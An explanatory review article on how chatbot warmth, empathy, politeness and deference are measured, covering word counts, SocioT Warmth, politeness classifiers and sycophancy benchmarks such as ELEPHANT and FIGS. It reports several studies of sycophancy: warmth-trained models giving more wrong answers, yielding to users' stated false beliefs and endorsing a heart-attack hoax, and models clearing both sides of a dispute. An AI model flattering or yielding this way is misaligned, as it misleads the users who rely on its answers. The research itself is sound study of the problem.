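In that analysis, "sorry" and "really sorry" were among the strongest predictors of a high rating, but they were also among the words that best identified Mistral, the lowest-rated model. A phrase can therefore predict higher ratings among individual replies and still be most typical of the model that readers like least. A developer who ranked the three models by how often they apologised would probably have put Mistral first.

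Some of the predictive words may also be on the list by chance. Lee and colleagues tested up to 220 words, word pairs and emojis on 360 replies. At the usual 5 percent significance level, five or six could have significant positive weights by chance alone, and the published list has 11. "Sorry", "valid" and "understanding" are plausible signs of empathy, but the list also contains "day", "environment" and "relationship", which may only reflect the topics of the posts.

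Their word model's predictions were off by 0.44 points on average, and they describe this as very good performance. Whether it is depends on how much the ratings vary. Their confidence intervals imply that a reply's average rating typically differed from its chatbot's overall average by only 0.2 to 0.35 points. If the word model was predicting those average ratings, it was less accurate than guessing the chatbot's overall average for every reply.

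Readers can easily detect large differences in empathy. In an earlier experiment with 15 posts, Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4 for replies with very low and very high empathy. Readers gave the low-empathy replies 2.21 and the high-empathy ones 4.14, but GPT-4's ordinary replies had scored 4.09. In one low-empathy reply, to someone who wanted to comfort a heartbroken colleague, GPT-4 wrote that the colleague would "be fine" and that it was "nice" that the user wanted to help. Both words are positive, but here they help to dismiss the problem.

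### Messages to patients

Empathy scores matter in medicine because AI can draft messages that patients will read as coming from their doctor. The best-known study, by Ayers and colleagues in 2023, compared ChatGPT's answers with those of physicians on a Reddit medical forum. Lee and colleagues estimate the gap in rated empathy at about 1.6 standard deviations, far larger than in most later studies. The physicians were volunteers and may have been trying to inform people quickly rather than comfort them.

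*Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) found a similarly large gap in a small study. Thirty people rated responses to nine scenarios, such as telling a patient about a serious illness. ChatGPT and Claude both averaged 4.1 out of 5 for compassion, and health professionals averaged 2.6. The professionals were paid volunteers from an online platform, and their responses may differ from what they would write to their own patients.

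Longer responses also tended to get higher compassion ratings. Readers may take length as a sign of care, or longer responses may contain more support. Length can make a poor score look valid. VADER scores could match readers' compassion ratings just because both tend to be higher for long messages. Bergner and colleagues checked whether length affected their own ratings and found no significant effect once they accounted for who had written the reply.

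Sentiment scores also depend on a message's subject, and a truthful message about a bad test result needs words like "cancer" and "pain". To test whether a score detects compassion in such messages, researchers would have to compare messages that deliver the same news.

### What readers' ratings depend on

Readers' ratings depend partly on who they think wrote the reply, so they are not a fixed standard. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. People rated identical AI-generated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. They also rated supposedly human messages lower when they believed AI had helped with them, even though nobody had suggested this.

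The penalty also applies to medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as less empathic when the label named AI, rather than a human, as the author (*d* = 0.27). The penalty was almost the same when the label named both a human and AI (*d* = 0.26). A doctor who carefully edits an AI draft and says so may therefore get little credit for the editing.

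Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, measured how much labeling replies as human or AI changes how their compassion ratings compare. Readers rated replies from GPT-4 and from people on a five-point scale, with or without accurate labels.

| Human writers | AI's lead without labels | AI's lead with labels |
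|---|---|---|
| Lay people chosen for their compassionate replies | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Accurate labels cut AI's lead by more than half in both comparisons, though AI stayed ahead. Whether a word-count score matches human judgement of the gap's size therefore depends partly on what the researchers told the readers.

Ratings without labels are better for judging the wording itself. Most people who use a chatbot know that it is one, so ratings with an AI label better indicate how users will experience the replies. If a developer only wants to compare two chatbots, the penalty for the AI label should largely cancel out as long as both have the same label.

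The choice of human writers also affects the comparison. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) always told participants who had written each reply. AI's lead in rated empathy was 0.83 points when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, but only 0.18 when the researchers used human replies selected for quality. A developer who claims that a chatbot is "more empathic than people" should therefore specify who wrote the human replies and how they were selected.

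Wenger and colleagues focused on a different measure, whether people choose to receive empathy from a human or an AI. Participants read about a distressing or happy situation, imagined themselves in it, and chose between decks of cards labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". They then received a reply from that source. In a fourth study, participants described situations from their own lives, and a stranger or GPT-4o replied to some of them.

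Participants chose the human in 57 to 62 percent of trials across the four studies, but they rated the AI replies as more empathic and said those replies made them feel more heard. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans was moderate, and in two of the studies about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time.

In Wenger and colleagues' study, participants chose a source before seeing a reply, so their choices reflected what they expected or valued in a source, while their ratings reflected what they then read. This difference makes the paradox less strange. It also means that no score based on the wording of the replies could have predicted the choices. In Bergner and colleagues' study, participants chose between finished replies, and 68 percent preferred the one from GPT-4o.

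Participants also thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, and they gave higher empathy ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger says it is unclear whether people really perceived effort or answered as if the AI were human. The same doubt applies to empathy ratings. Someone who gives a chatbot 6 out of 7 may mean that it cares, or that a person who wrote those words would seem to care.

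More specific questions can help separate these meanings. Wenger and colleagues also asked whether a reply felt authentic and whether participants felt connected to the responder, and AI replies did not reliably outperform high-quality human replies on either question. A developer who asks only how empathic a reply is may miss the qualities on which people and chatbots differ least, or on which people do better.

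Nearly all of these ratings are for single replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that people may not notice the models' template the first few times, but that it may become obvious after repeated use. Their raters each saw four to eight replies, some written by people, while a regular user might see hundreds from the same model. Replies that sound attentive at first can later sound automatic, so developers who want to know how warm a chatbot seems to its regular users have to ask people who have used it for weeks.

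## Experiments that train models to score higher on warmth

Studies of existing replies can show that a score correlates with readers' ratings. Training a model to sound warmer also lets researchers check whether the score rises, whether readers notice, and what else changes in the replies. The best-known experiment of this kind used SocioT Warmth, a score that needs no word list.

### How SocioT Warmth works

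*HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) computes the score with GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and multiplying these estimates gives the probability of the whole text. The paper puts short openings that name a speaker before a text, then compares the text's probability after warm speakers with its probability after cold ones.

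| Warm openings | Cold openings |
|---|---|
| "The friend said" | "The stranger said" |
| "The lover said" | "The enemy said" |
| "The mentor said" | "The examiner said" |
| "The idol said" | "The dictator said" |

The score is the logarithm of a ratio:

warmth score = log [P(warm openings + text) ÷ P(cold openings + text)]

Each P is the sum of the probabilities for four openings, averaged over 100 runs. A text scores log 3 ≈ 1.1 if it is three times as probable with the warm openings, 0 if it is equally probable with both sets of openings, and −1.1 if it is a third as probable with the warm ones.

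*Words of Warmth* (Mohammad, 2025) is a word list with trust and sociability ratings for over 26,000 English words. Such lists don't fully capture how people express warmth in context, according to *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026), which introduces more than 1,600 labelled sentences. SocioT uses GPT-2, which processes words in order, so it could count "Who is with him tonight?" as warm even though none of its words is on a list of caring words. But SocioT, like a word list, doesn't take the user's message into account.

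SocioT also uses only the first 300 characters of a text, or about 50 words. Cheng and colleagues consider this enough to judge what kind of speaker a text suggests, but it is a problem for chatbots that open with pleasantries. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the preprint of the training experiment described below, gives an example. A version of GPT-4o trained to be warm was asked which war without American involvement had the most casualties. It first told the user how special it was that they felt comfortable sharing, then named the Second World War and went on to mention that the United States had played a significant role in it. The pleasantry takes up 93 of the 300 characters, and the limit falls before the mention of the American role, so SocioT would score the friendly opening and the wrong answer but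 not the clause that shows the answer is wrong.

### What the validation covered

Four students each annotated 600 texts, 120 per dimension, for five dimensions: warmth, human-like tone, social closeness, gender and status. Half the texts were model outputs and half came from the web. For warmth, the students decided whether each text seemed to come from a warm or a cold source.

The raters agreed moderately on warmth, with a Fleiss' kappa above 0.4. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.4 means they agree on 70 percent of texts.

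The students knew the project because they were working on closely related research. Cheng and colleagues saw this as useful context, but the students may also have known what kind of text the score was supposed to pick out. They were also asked who a text seemed to come from, which is how the score is framed. A user might answer differently if asked how warm a reply to their own message felt.

Texts that most of the students labelled warm scored higher on average than those labelled cold (*p* < 0.001), but the two groups could still overlap a lot. The smallest difference for any of the five dimensions was *d* = 0.78. At that size, a randomly chosen text from the higher group would outscore one from the lower group only about 71 percent of the time, though the percentage for warmth may be higher. Cheng and colleagues also chose texts from across the range of scores, which makes the groups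 easier to separate than they would be among ordinary chatbot replies.

A test of group averages can't establish that the score correctly ranks two fairly warm replies, which is what a developer choosing between two assistants needs. It also can't separate tone from topic. Cheng and colleagues list "How do I talk to a friend about their boyfriend?" as an output with a positive warmth score and "This election used FPTP" (first past the post) as one with a negative score. These differ in topic, but neither is noticeably kind or unkind. The researchers dropped a planned competence score because they couldn't distinguish it from the topic of the prompt, and the warmth score may have a milder version of the same problem.

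### Overlap with human-like tone, femininity and status

Cheng and colleagues used LIWC to compare the quarter of texts that scored highest on warmth with the quarter that scored lowest. The high-scoring texts contained more personal pronouns, especially "you", and more positive tone words. The low-scoring texts had longer words and sentences, more articles, more words about politics and power, and higher Analytical Thinking scores.

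The negative link with Analytical Thinking fits LIWC's description of low-scoring language as friendlier, but it does not fit Bergner and colleagues' use of high scores as a sign of empathy.

The same method gives a score for human-like tone, HumT, which compares how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" and after "It said". Across the datasets, HumT correlated with the other four scores as follows:

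| SocioT score | Correlation with human-like tone |
|---|---|
| Social closeness | .87 |
| Femininity | .47 |
| Warmth | .45 |
| Status | −.80 |

Human-like text therefore tends to score as warmer, more feminine and lower in status. Cheng and colleagues treat this mainly as a harm, because chatbots that sound both feminine and subservient reinforce a stereotype. It is also a problem of discriminant validity, because all five scores come from the same formula and the same small model, and so may partly measure something they share, such as how conversational a text is.

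As a rough check based on Campbell and Fiske's rules, the warmth score should correlate more strongly with people's judgements of warmth than with another trait measured by the same method, so its correlation with those judgements should exceed .45. If about half the texts were labelled warm, a correlation of .45 would correspond to a *d* of about 1.0. The smallest *d* in the validation study, 0.78, corresponds to a correlation of only about .36. Whether warmth passes depends on its own *d*, which can't be worked out from the description "statistically significant".

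The status score may be a poor measure of deference because it seems to depend heavily on grammar. It compares openings such as "He commanded" with openings such as "He pleaded". The question "What is cryptography?" scores low in status, while the instruction "Cook the turkey and other foods in advance" scores high. "No, I remember our conversation" also scores low, although it apparently contradicts the other person.

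### Training five models on warmer replies

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define a model's warmth as the extent to which its outputs lead users to infer good intentions. This defines perceived warmth, so measures of it should be checked against readers' judgments.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models, or trained them further, on the rewritten replies: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

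Ibrahim and colleagues gave every version of each model the same 1,500 new prompts and scored the replies with SocioT Warmth. Scores rose steeply over the first two epochs (complete passes through the training examples) and then levelled off, so the main comparisons are between each original model and its version after two epochs. Because all versions answered the same prompts, differences in topic can't explain the rise.

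The rise is weaker evidence that the score is valid than it looks, because the training target and the measure were nearly the same. According to the preprint, the rewriting instructions asked for messages that sounded as if they came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend", and SocioT checks whether a text sounds like something a friend said. The article also lists warm openings such as "My friend said" but gives the cold ones as "The stranger said", which may be an error in the description. If the researchers did run the score that way, it was closer to Cheng and colleagues' separate score for social closeness, which uses "My friend said".

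Ibrahim and colleagues also collected human ratings, which confirmed that people perceived the trained models' outputs as warmer than the original models' outputs. The article reports this result in one sentence and leaves the details to its supplement. The result supports the claim that training increased perceived warmth, but not that a given rise in SocioT corresponds to a given rise in perceived warmth.

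### What happened to accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the original and warm models on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers. In a sample of 235, it agreed with one human marker 90 percent of the time and with another 86 percent of the time.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets. Their error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for the task and the chatbot.

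The headline figures are harder to interpret because neither matches the average increase. The article's abstract reports error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, while the university's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), reports 10 to 30 *percent* more mistakes. The average increase was 7.43 points, below the range in the abstract, and the average relative increase was about 60 percent, well above the range in the press release. The preprint's detailed results show increases of more than 20 points in particular models and conditions. The table gives the increase in errors in percentage points.

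| Model | Plain question | User states a false belief | User is sad | Sad, with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

The effect of warmth training on accuracy varied widely between models. Llama 8B answered plain questions about as well as before, while Mistral Small lost 15 points. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the average gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user was sad. In the preprint's figures, however, the gap widened for only three of the five models and narrowed for GPT-4o and Mistral Small.

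The sycophancy test added a wrong belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models were already about 7 points less accurate when the user stated no belief, so the remaining 3 or 4 points are the better estimate of how much more readily they gave in to the user. Training for a friendly tone therefore appears to have also increased deference.

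### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning on examples of any style can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their replies averaged 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

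The strongest control used the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Three models trained on these replies did about as well as before fine-tuning or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. This suggests that fine-tuning on these conversations does not in itself make models less accurate.

But the cold replies were also more concise than the warm ones, and a concise, direct style may suit factual questions. A cleaner control would train the models on the original replies, unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, with Llama 8B and two models that Ibrahim and colleagues hadn't trained. They used a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source. Accuracy, averaged over the three models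 and the test sets for trivia, misconceptions and medicine, fell by 6.3 points after training on unchanged replies and by 5.9 points after training on warm ones. They conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, and that warmth is not the root cause.

This seriously challenges the original explanation but doesn't show that it is wrong. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, which gives a model more opportunity to lose what it knew, and their explanation doesn't easily account for the cold models' good results. To learn how much of the 7.43 points was due to warmth, someone would need to train Ibrahim and colleagues' five models on the unchanged replies.

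Another of Shi and colleagues' experiments weakens their own conclusion. They built a smaller training set that resembled the test questions and wrote two versions of its replies, one uniformly warm and one with a tone that suited each task. Warm training now did little harm to most factual scores. On a test of honesty, however, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, it lowered the scores of all three models:

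| Model | Original | Uniformly warm | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The test has only 125 items, so a difference of less than about 12 points could be due to chance. The two versions differed by 15 points for Llama and 29 for Qwen. The user prompts were the same in both, so the style of the replies probably affected honesty in these two models.

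Developers can also make a model warmer by instruction alone, with mixed effects on accuracy. In Ibrahim and colleagues' preprint, telling Llama 70B to be warm raised its accuracy on plain questions by 4.4 points, while the same instruction lowered Qwen 32B's by 4.1. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on mathematics problems fell steadily from 91.5 to 84.6 percent as the instructions got warmer. In contrast, a general instruction to be warm improved Llama 3.1 8B's mathematics score from 39.0 to 64.6 percent but halved its score on medical reasoning. A warm tone can therefore lower accuracy, but a developer could not tell by how much from a warmth score.

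### What a higher score is evidence of

The training experiment provides experimental evidence for SocioT that LIWC's emotion counts lack for chatbots. When researchers deliberately changed the models' style, the score rose and readers perceived the change. This comes closer than a simple correlation to meeting the condition set by Borsboom and colleagues, that variation in the attribute should cause variation in the score. Comparing each model with its own earlier version also avoids most of the problems caused by differences in phrasing between models.

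A simple score could plausibly pick up this kind of warmth, because readers seem to judge it largely from wording. Deas and McKeown (*Artificial Impressions*, 2025) had language models write short messages in the voice of users with warm or cold traits. Four annotators usually identified the warmer message of a pair (κ = 0.75), and a classifier based only on which words occurred detected warmth much better than competence.

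Still, the rewriting instructions specified contractions, "we" and an informal style as well as empathy and reassurance, so the SocioT scores may mainly reflect informality. Researchers could test this by scoring replies that separate warmth from informality, such as a careless "Nah, can't help you there" and a formal but kind "I was sorry to learn of your father's illness." If the careless reply scored higher, the score would be measuring casual speech more than warmth. Shi and colleagues class SocioT among "shallow warmth proxies" and trained their own empathy evaluators instead.

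A warmth score can be right about a reply's tone even when the reply fails the user, which is the larger difficulty for anyone who wants to know whether a model treats users well. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary page for the experiment (2026) quotes a warm model's answer to whether coughing stops a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but the warm model answered that it was "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Readers might well perceive this as friendly, and a high warmth score for it would be accurate, even though someone having a heart attack needs an ambulance.

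Emotional support has a similar problem, even where there is no fact to get wrong. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, reports that their dominant failure is substituting warmth for substance, and that evaluations with a single score reward it. Measures of flattery can also penalise good listening. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), almost every reply that researchers had rewritten to show more listening was flagged as validating or more positive, two of the signs of social sycophancy.

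People don't always want more warmth. Cheng and colleagues analysed over 400,000 examples from five datasets in which people chose between model replies, and found that the preferred replies scored lower on warmth. Most of the examples were general requests, and people asking for emotional support may choose differently. In a smaller study, some participants objected to the pretence of feeling, and one disliked a reply "implying that it's sorry" when an AI has no feelings.

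In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, Ibrahim says the lesson is that a warmer answer isn't necessarily more accurate, not that warmth is bad. She also describes follow-up trials in which people discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI over several weeks. The conversations made them feel good at the time, but they became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. A score for a single reply, especially one based on only its first 300 characters, could not have detected this decline.

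## Politeness scores compared with tests of deference

A politeness score is the most obvious automatic measure of deference, because people tend to be more polite to those who have power over them. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness explains this through *face*, the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. Compliments and thanks protect positive face, the wish for approval. Apologies, hedges and indirect questions protect negative face, the wish to be free from imposition. For example, "Would you mind moving your car?" leaves the driver more room to refuse than "Move your car" does.

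In the theory, how polite a speaker needs to be depends on three things:

threat to face = social distance + the listener's power + size of the imposition

Of the factors that make people polite, only the listener's power has much to do with deference. Someone who asks a stranger of equal rank for a large favour will also be very polite.

### How a politeness classifier learns

*A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-known politeness classifier. It was trained on the Stanford Politeness Corpus, a set of almost 11,000 requests from Wikipedia and the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Each request had exactly two sentences, the second of them a question. Five raters marked each request on a slider from very impolite to very polite, imagining that a co-worker had emailed it.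 The researchers put the raters' scores on a common scale and averaged them, so an average request scores 0 and the standard deviation is 0.7.

They then looked for 20 politeness strategies in the Wikipedia requests. The table gives the average score of requests that used some of them.

| Strategy | Example | Average politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that" | 0.87 |
| Deference | "Nice work so far on your rewrite" | 0.78 |
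| "Could" or "would" | "Could you" | 0.47 |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 |
| Factuality | "In fact you did link" | −0.38 |

The politeness strategy labelled "deference" is praise for someone's work, so a high count for it is little evidence that the writer defers to other people. Phrases such as "in fact", which people often use to correct each other, are associated with low politeness scores. A politeness score may therefore fall when a model disagrees, which would connect it indirectly with deference.

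The classifier learned to separate the most polite quarter of requests from the least polite quarter, using individual words as well as the strategies. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Training site | Test site | Classifier accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| Wikipedia | Stack Exchange | 67.5% | 80.9% |
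| Stack Exchange | Wikipedia | 75.4% | 86.7% |

These figures leave out the middle half of the requests. All five raters agreed on whether one of those requests was polite or impolite only 3 to 8 percent of the time, and they would have agreed about 6 percent of the time if they had guessed at random. Some of this low agreement is unavoidable, because many requests are in the middle because raters disagreed about them. But when a developer compares two ordinary assistants, their replies will often differ less in politeness than the extreme requests on which the researchers tested the classifier.

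Accuracy on Stack Exchange also fell by more than ten points when the training requests came from Wikipedia. Most chatbot replies differ from the requests on both sites because they answer a request instead of making one.

Word lists can also predict politeness if a model learns how to weight them. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) trained classifiers on the same corpus and found that PoliteLex, a list made for politeness, did only slightly worse than LIWC's categories. Inferring deference from politeness is less well supported.

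Research on people gives some support for treating politeness as a sign of deference. On Stack Exchange, requests in the comments below a question scored 0.65 on a politeness classifier's scale from 0 to 1 when they came from the person who had asked it, and 0.52 when they came from someone answering. Wikipedia editors became less polite after winning an election for administrator. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found the same pattern using human ratings instead of the classifier. These results connect politeness with needing something from others, but the study didn't measure who gave in during a disagreement.

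### Politeness and pronouns in model replies

Models use politeness strategies differently from people. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked 156 people and three models what one person would say about another's performance, such as a presentation. The instructions specified how good the performance was and, in most cases, whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. People used less hedging and indirectness as the performance got better, but the models kept using these strategies even in favourable feedback. A deference score based on counting hedges would therefore be higher for the models than for people even when there was no criticism to soften.

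LIWC's Clout score has a similar problem. It is based on studies, led by Ewa Kacewicz and James Pennebaker, that linked pronoun use to status. According to The American Scholar, the link held both for existing status, as in emails between a student and a professor, and for status the researchers had assigned. Graesser and colleagues describe the subject of this work as *relative* rank within small groups. The evidence is therefore about how people in the same group differ, but a Clout score for a chatbot's replies usually compares them with a general collection of texts.

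A chatbot may score low on Clout only because its developer wants it to report what it does, as in "I checked the file, I ran the tests and I found two errors." SocioT's status score has the same weakness, since Cheng and colleagues found that model outputs with low status scores contained more "I" and other pronouns.

### One reply in each cell

A chatbot's politeness and its tendency to yield to the user can vary separately. Suppose a tenant is using a chatbot to write a letter ending a lease. The chatbot has read clause 9, which requires 60 days' notice, but the tenant insists that the notice period is 30 days and wants the letter to say so.

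| | Holds firm | Yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Polite** | "Thanks for checking. I am sorry to disagree, but I read clause 9 as 60 days. Could you look again?" | "Thanks for checking. Sorry about that. You know your lease best, so 30 days it is. Could you look again?" |
| **Blunt** | "No. I checked clause 9, and it says 60 days." | "Fine. Your letter now says 30 days, not 60 days." |

A toy politeness score gives one point each for thanks, an apology and "could you". The pronoun score from the hospital example rises with "you" and falls with "I". As with Clout, a higher pronoun score is supposed to mean higher status.

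| Reply | Toy politeness | Toy pronoun score | Yields? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, holds firm | 3 | 5 − 10 = −5 | No |
| Polite, yields | 3 | 15 − 0 = +15 | Yes |
| Blunt, holds firm | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 | No |
| Blunt, yields | 0 | 10 − 0 = +10 | Yes |

The politeness score separates the rows of the first table (polite and blunt replies) but not its columns (replies that correct the user and replies that give in). An analyst who treats polite replies as deferential will therefore count the polite correction as giving in and the blunt reply that gives in as independent. This classifies two of the four replies correctly, which is no better than guessing.

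The pronoun score gives both yielding replies higher status than both firm ones, the reverse of what a measure of deference should do. Other wording could change this result. For example, "I was wrong, I'll fix it" also yields but would get a low status score.

Failing to detect deference is an especially serious error when the reply is blunt. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied whether a chatbot was complimentary or neutral and whether it adapted its position to the user's. Complimentary chatbots that adapted seemed less authentic and lost trust, while neutral ones that adapted seemed more authentic and gained trust. Users may notice flattery and discount it, but they seem to take neutral agreement as an independent opinion.

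### Testing whether a model drops a correct answer

A behavioural test of deference creates a situation in which yielding would be a mistake, then checks what the model does. For factual questions, the usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a question neutrally and keep it only if the model answers correctly.
2. Ask again in a slightly different form, and drop the question if the answer changes.
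3. Add a user's wrong opinion, or object to the correct answer.
4. Count how often the model switches to the wrong answer.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses a version of this with multiple-choice questions, swapping the answer options in the second step. Its measure is:

sycophancy rate = known questions that a wrong opinion flips ÷ all known questions

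The first two steps matter because a model that doesn't know the answer may reasonably accept the user's. The counting rule also affects the results, because a question counts here if *at least one* wrong opinion flips the model's answer. If each wrong opinion had an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, trying three would flip about 27 percent of answers (1 − 0.9³). Rates from tests that try different numbers of opinions are not comparable.

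Models can also agree with users because the users are right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates this kind of agreement from sycophancy by comparing the user's claim with the correct answer. A model that accepts "18 − 12 = 5" is sycophantic if it would otherwise have answered 6. The experiment on warmth training used the same kind of test when it added false beliefs to questions.

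Another problem is that a user may produce new evidence in a longer conversation. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticise an earlier test, SycEval, for treating any change of answer after an objection as sycophancy. In their example, a team lead believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A model that has called this unproven should change its answer if the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, but not because the team lead says "I need you to take my side".

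In each of FIGS's 500 scenarios, a simulated user talks to a model for ten turns. An AI judge scores sycophancy separately from how well the model acknowledges the user's feelings. The eight models tended to yield under sustained pressure, and instructions to put accuracy first tended to make them cold. The failure rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that another model had failed.

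### Taking the user's side in a dispute

Personal disputes rarely have a correct answer to check a reply against. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines *social sycophancy* as protecting the user's face too much, and compares models with people. An AI judge labelled replies to 3,027 requests for advice.

| Behaviour | 11 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
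| Is indirect instead of giving clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which presented the first version of the benchmark, classed validation and indirect language as matters of expression, and accepting the user's framing as a matter of content. The validation and indirect language scores are therefore close to what a politeness tool measures, and high scores on them don't establish that a model has given up a judgement.

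ELEPHANT's test of moral sycophancy comes closer to measuring deference. It uses 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took posts where the forum had judged the writer not at fault, then had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's perspective. Models had to answer with only the forum's abbreviation for "at fault" or "not at fault". On average, they told both parties they were not at fault in 48 percent of conflicts. A politeness score could not detect this behavior, because the answers contain no polite wording.

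The 48 percent may include some reasonable verdicts, since a model sees only one party's account at a time and GPT-4o may have made some wrongdoers look better than they were. The rate also varies widely between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cleared both parties in 15 percent of conflicts and Qwen 2.5 7B in 62 percent. But when giving advice, Claude exceeded the human rate of validation by 54 percentage points and Qwen by only 29. A developer who chose between them by validation rate would therefore pick Qwen, which cleared both parties four times as often.

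Across all 11 models, the published scores for validation in advice are almost uncorrelated with those for clearing both parties of blame (about −.04). Scores for indirectness correlate with those for clearing both parties at about .61, which is borderline significant with so few models. Indirect wording may therefore carry some information about deference that sympathetic wording does not.

Cheng and Jurafsky (2025) report that 11 models affirm users' actions 50 percent more than people do. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang, found less moral sycophancy in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

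Behavioural tests can also give conflicting results. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that, among the models covered by both SycEval and ELEPHANT, Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT. The tests measure different things, so a developer has to specify whether "deferential" means abandoning facts under pressure or siding with the user in a quarrel.

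Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) applied behavioural criteria to real conversations. It drew on a random sample of 1 million conversations, about 6 percent of which sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier judged, among other things, whether Claude pushed back and kept its position when challenged. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reports sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. A low rate can partly reflect easy conversations, because a model has no mistaken claims to yield to if users never make any.

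### Measuring tone and yielding on the same replies

The best evidence on whether tone reveals deference comes from studies that measure both in the same text. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* examined *conversational receptiveness*, which means showing a willingness to engage with someone else's view, for example by acknowledging it and hedging one's own claims. The researchers used Reddit posts by people who were in the wrong and kept only replies that told them so. They scored social sycophancy by adding up four signs: validation, indirectness, accepting the user's framing and positivity.

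Among these replies, receptiveness and social sycophancy correlated at .64, even though every reply disagreed with the user. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the human replies to be more receptive without changing the verdict. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9 percent of cases and raised receptiveness by 1.5 standard deviations, but they also scored much higher for sycophancy.

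A rewrite can keep a reply's verdict but weaken it, so the researchers also asked 200 people to compare original and rewritten replies. Participants expected the person in the wrong to be more likely to listen to the receptive rewrite. They also rated its quality 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale when a human had written the original, but only 0.13 points higher when a model had. The study measured what participants expected, not whether anyone accepted the criticism.

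Existing politeness software did poorly even at measuring tone. Its scores correlated at .34 with human ratings of receptiveness, so they explained about 12 percent of the variation in those ratings. Features scored by a language model correlated at .48.

A model's tone and deference can still change together. Simply telling models to be more receptive could make them more deferential, but this did not happen when the researchers first anchored each model to its independent judgement. A developer who makes a model more polite should therefore repeat the behavioural tests, even if the two traits are separate in principle.

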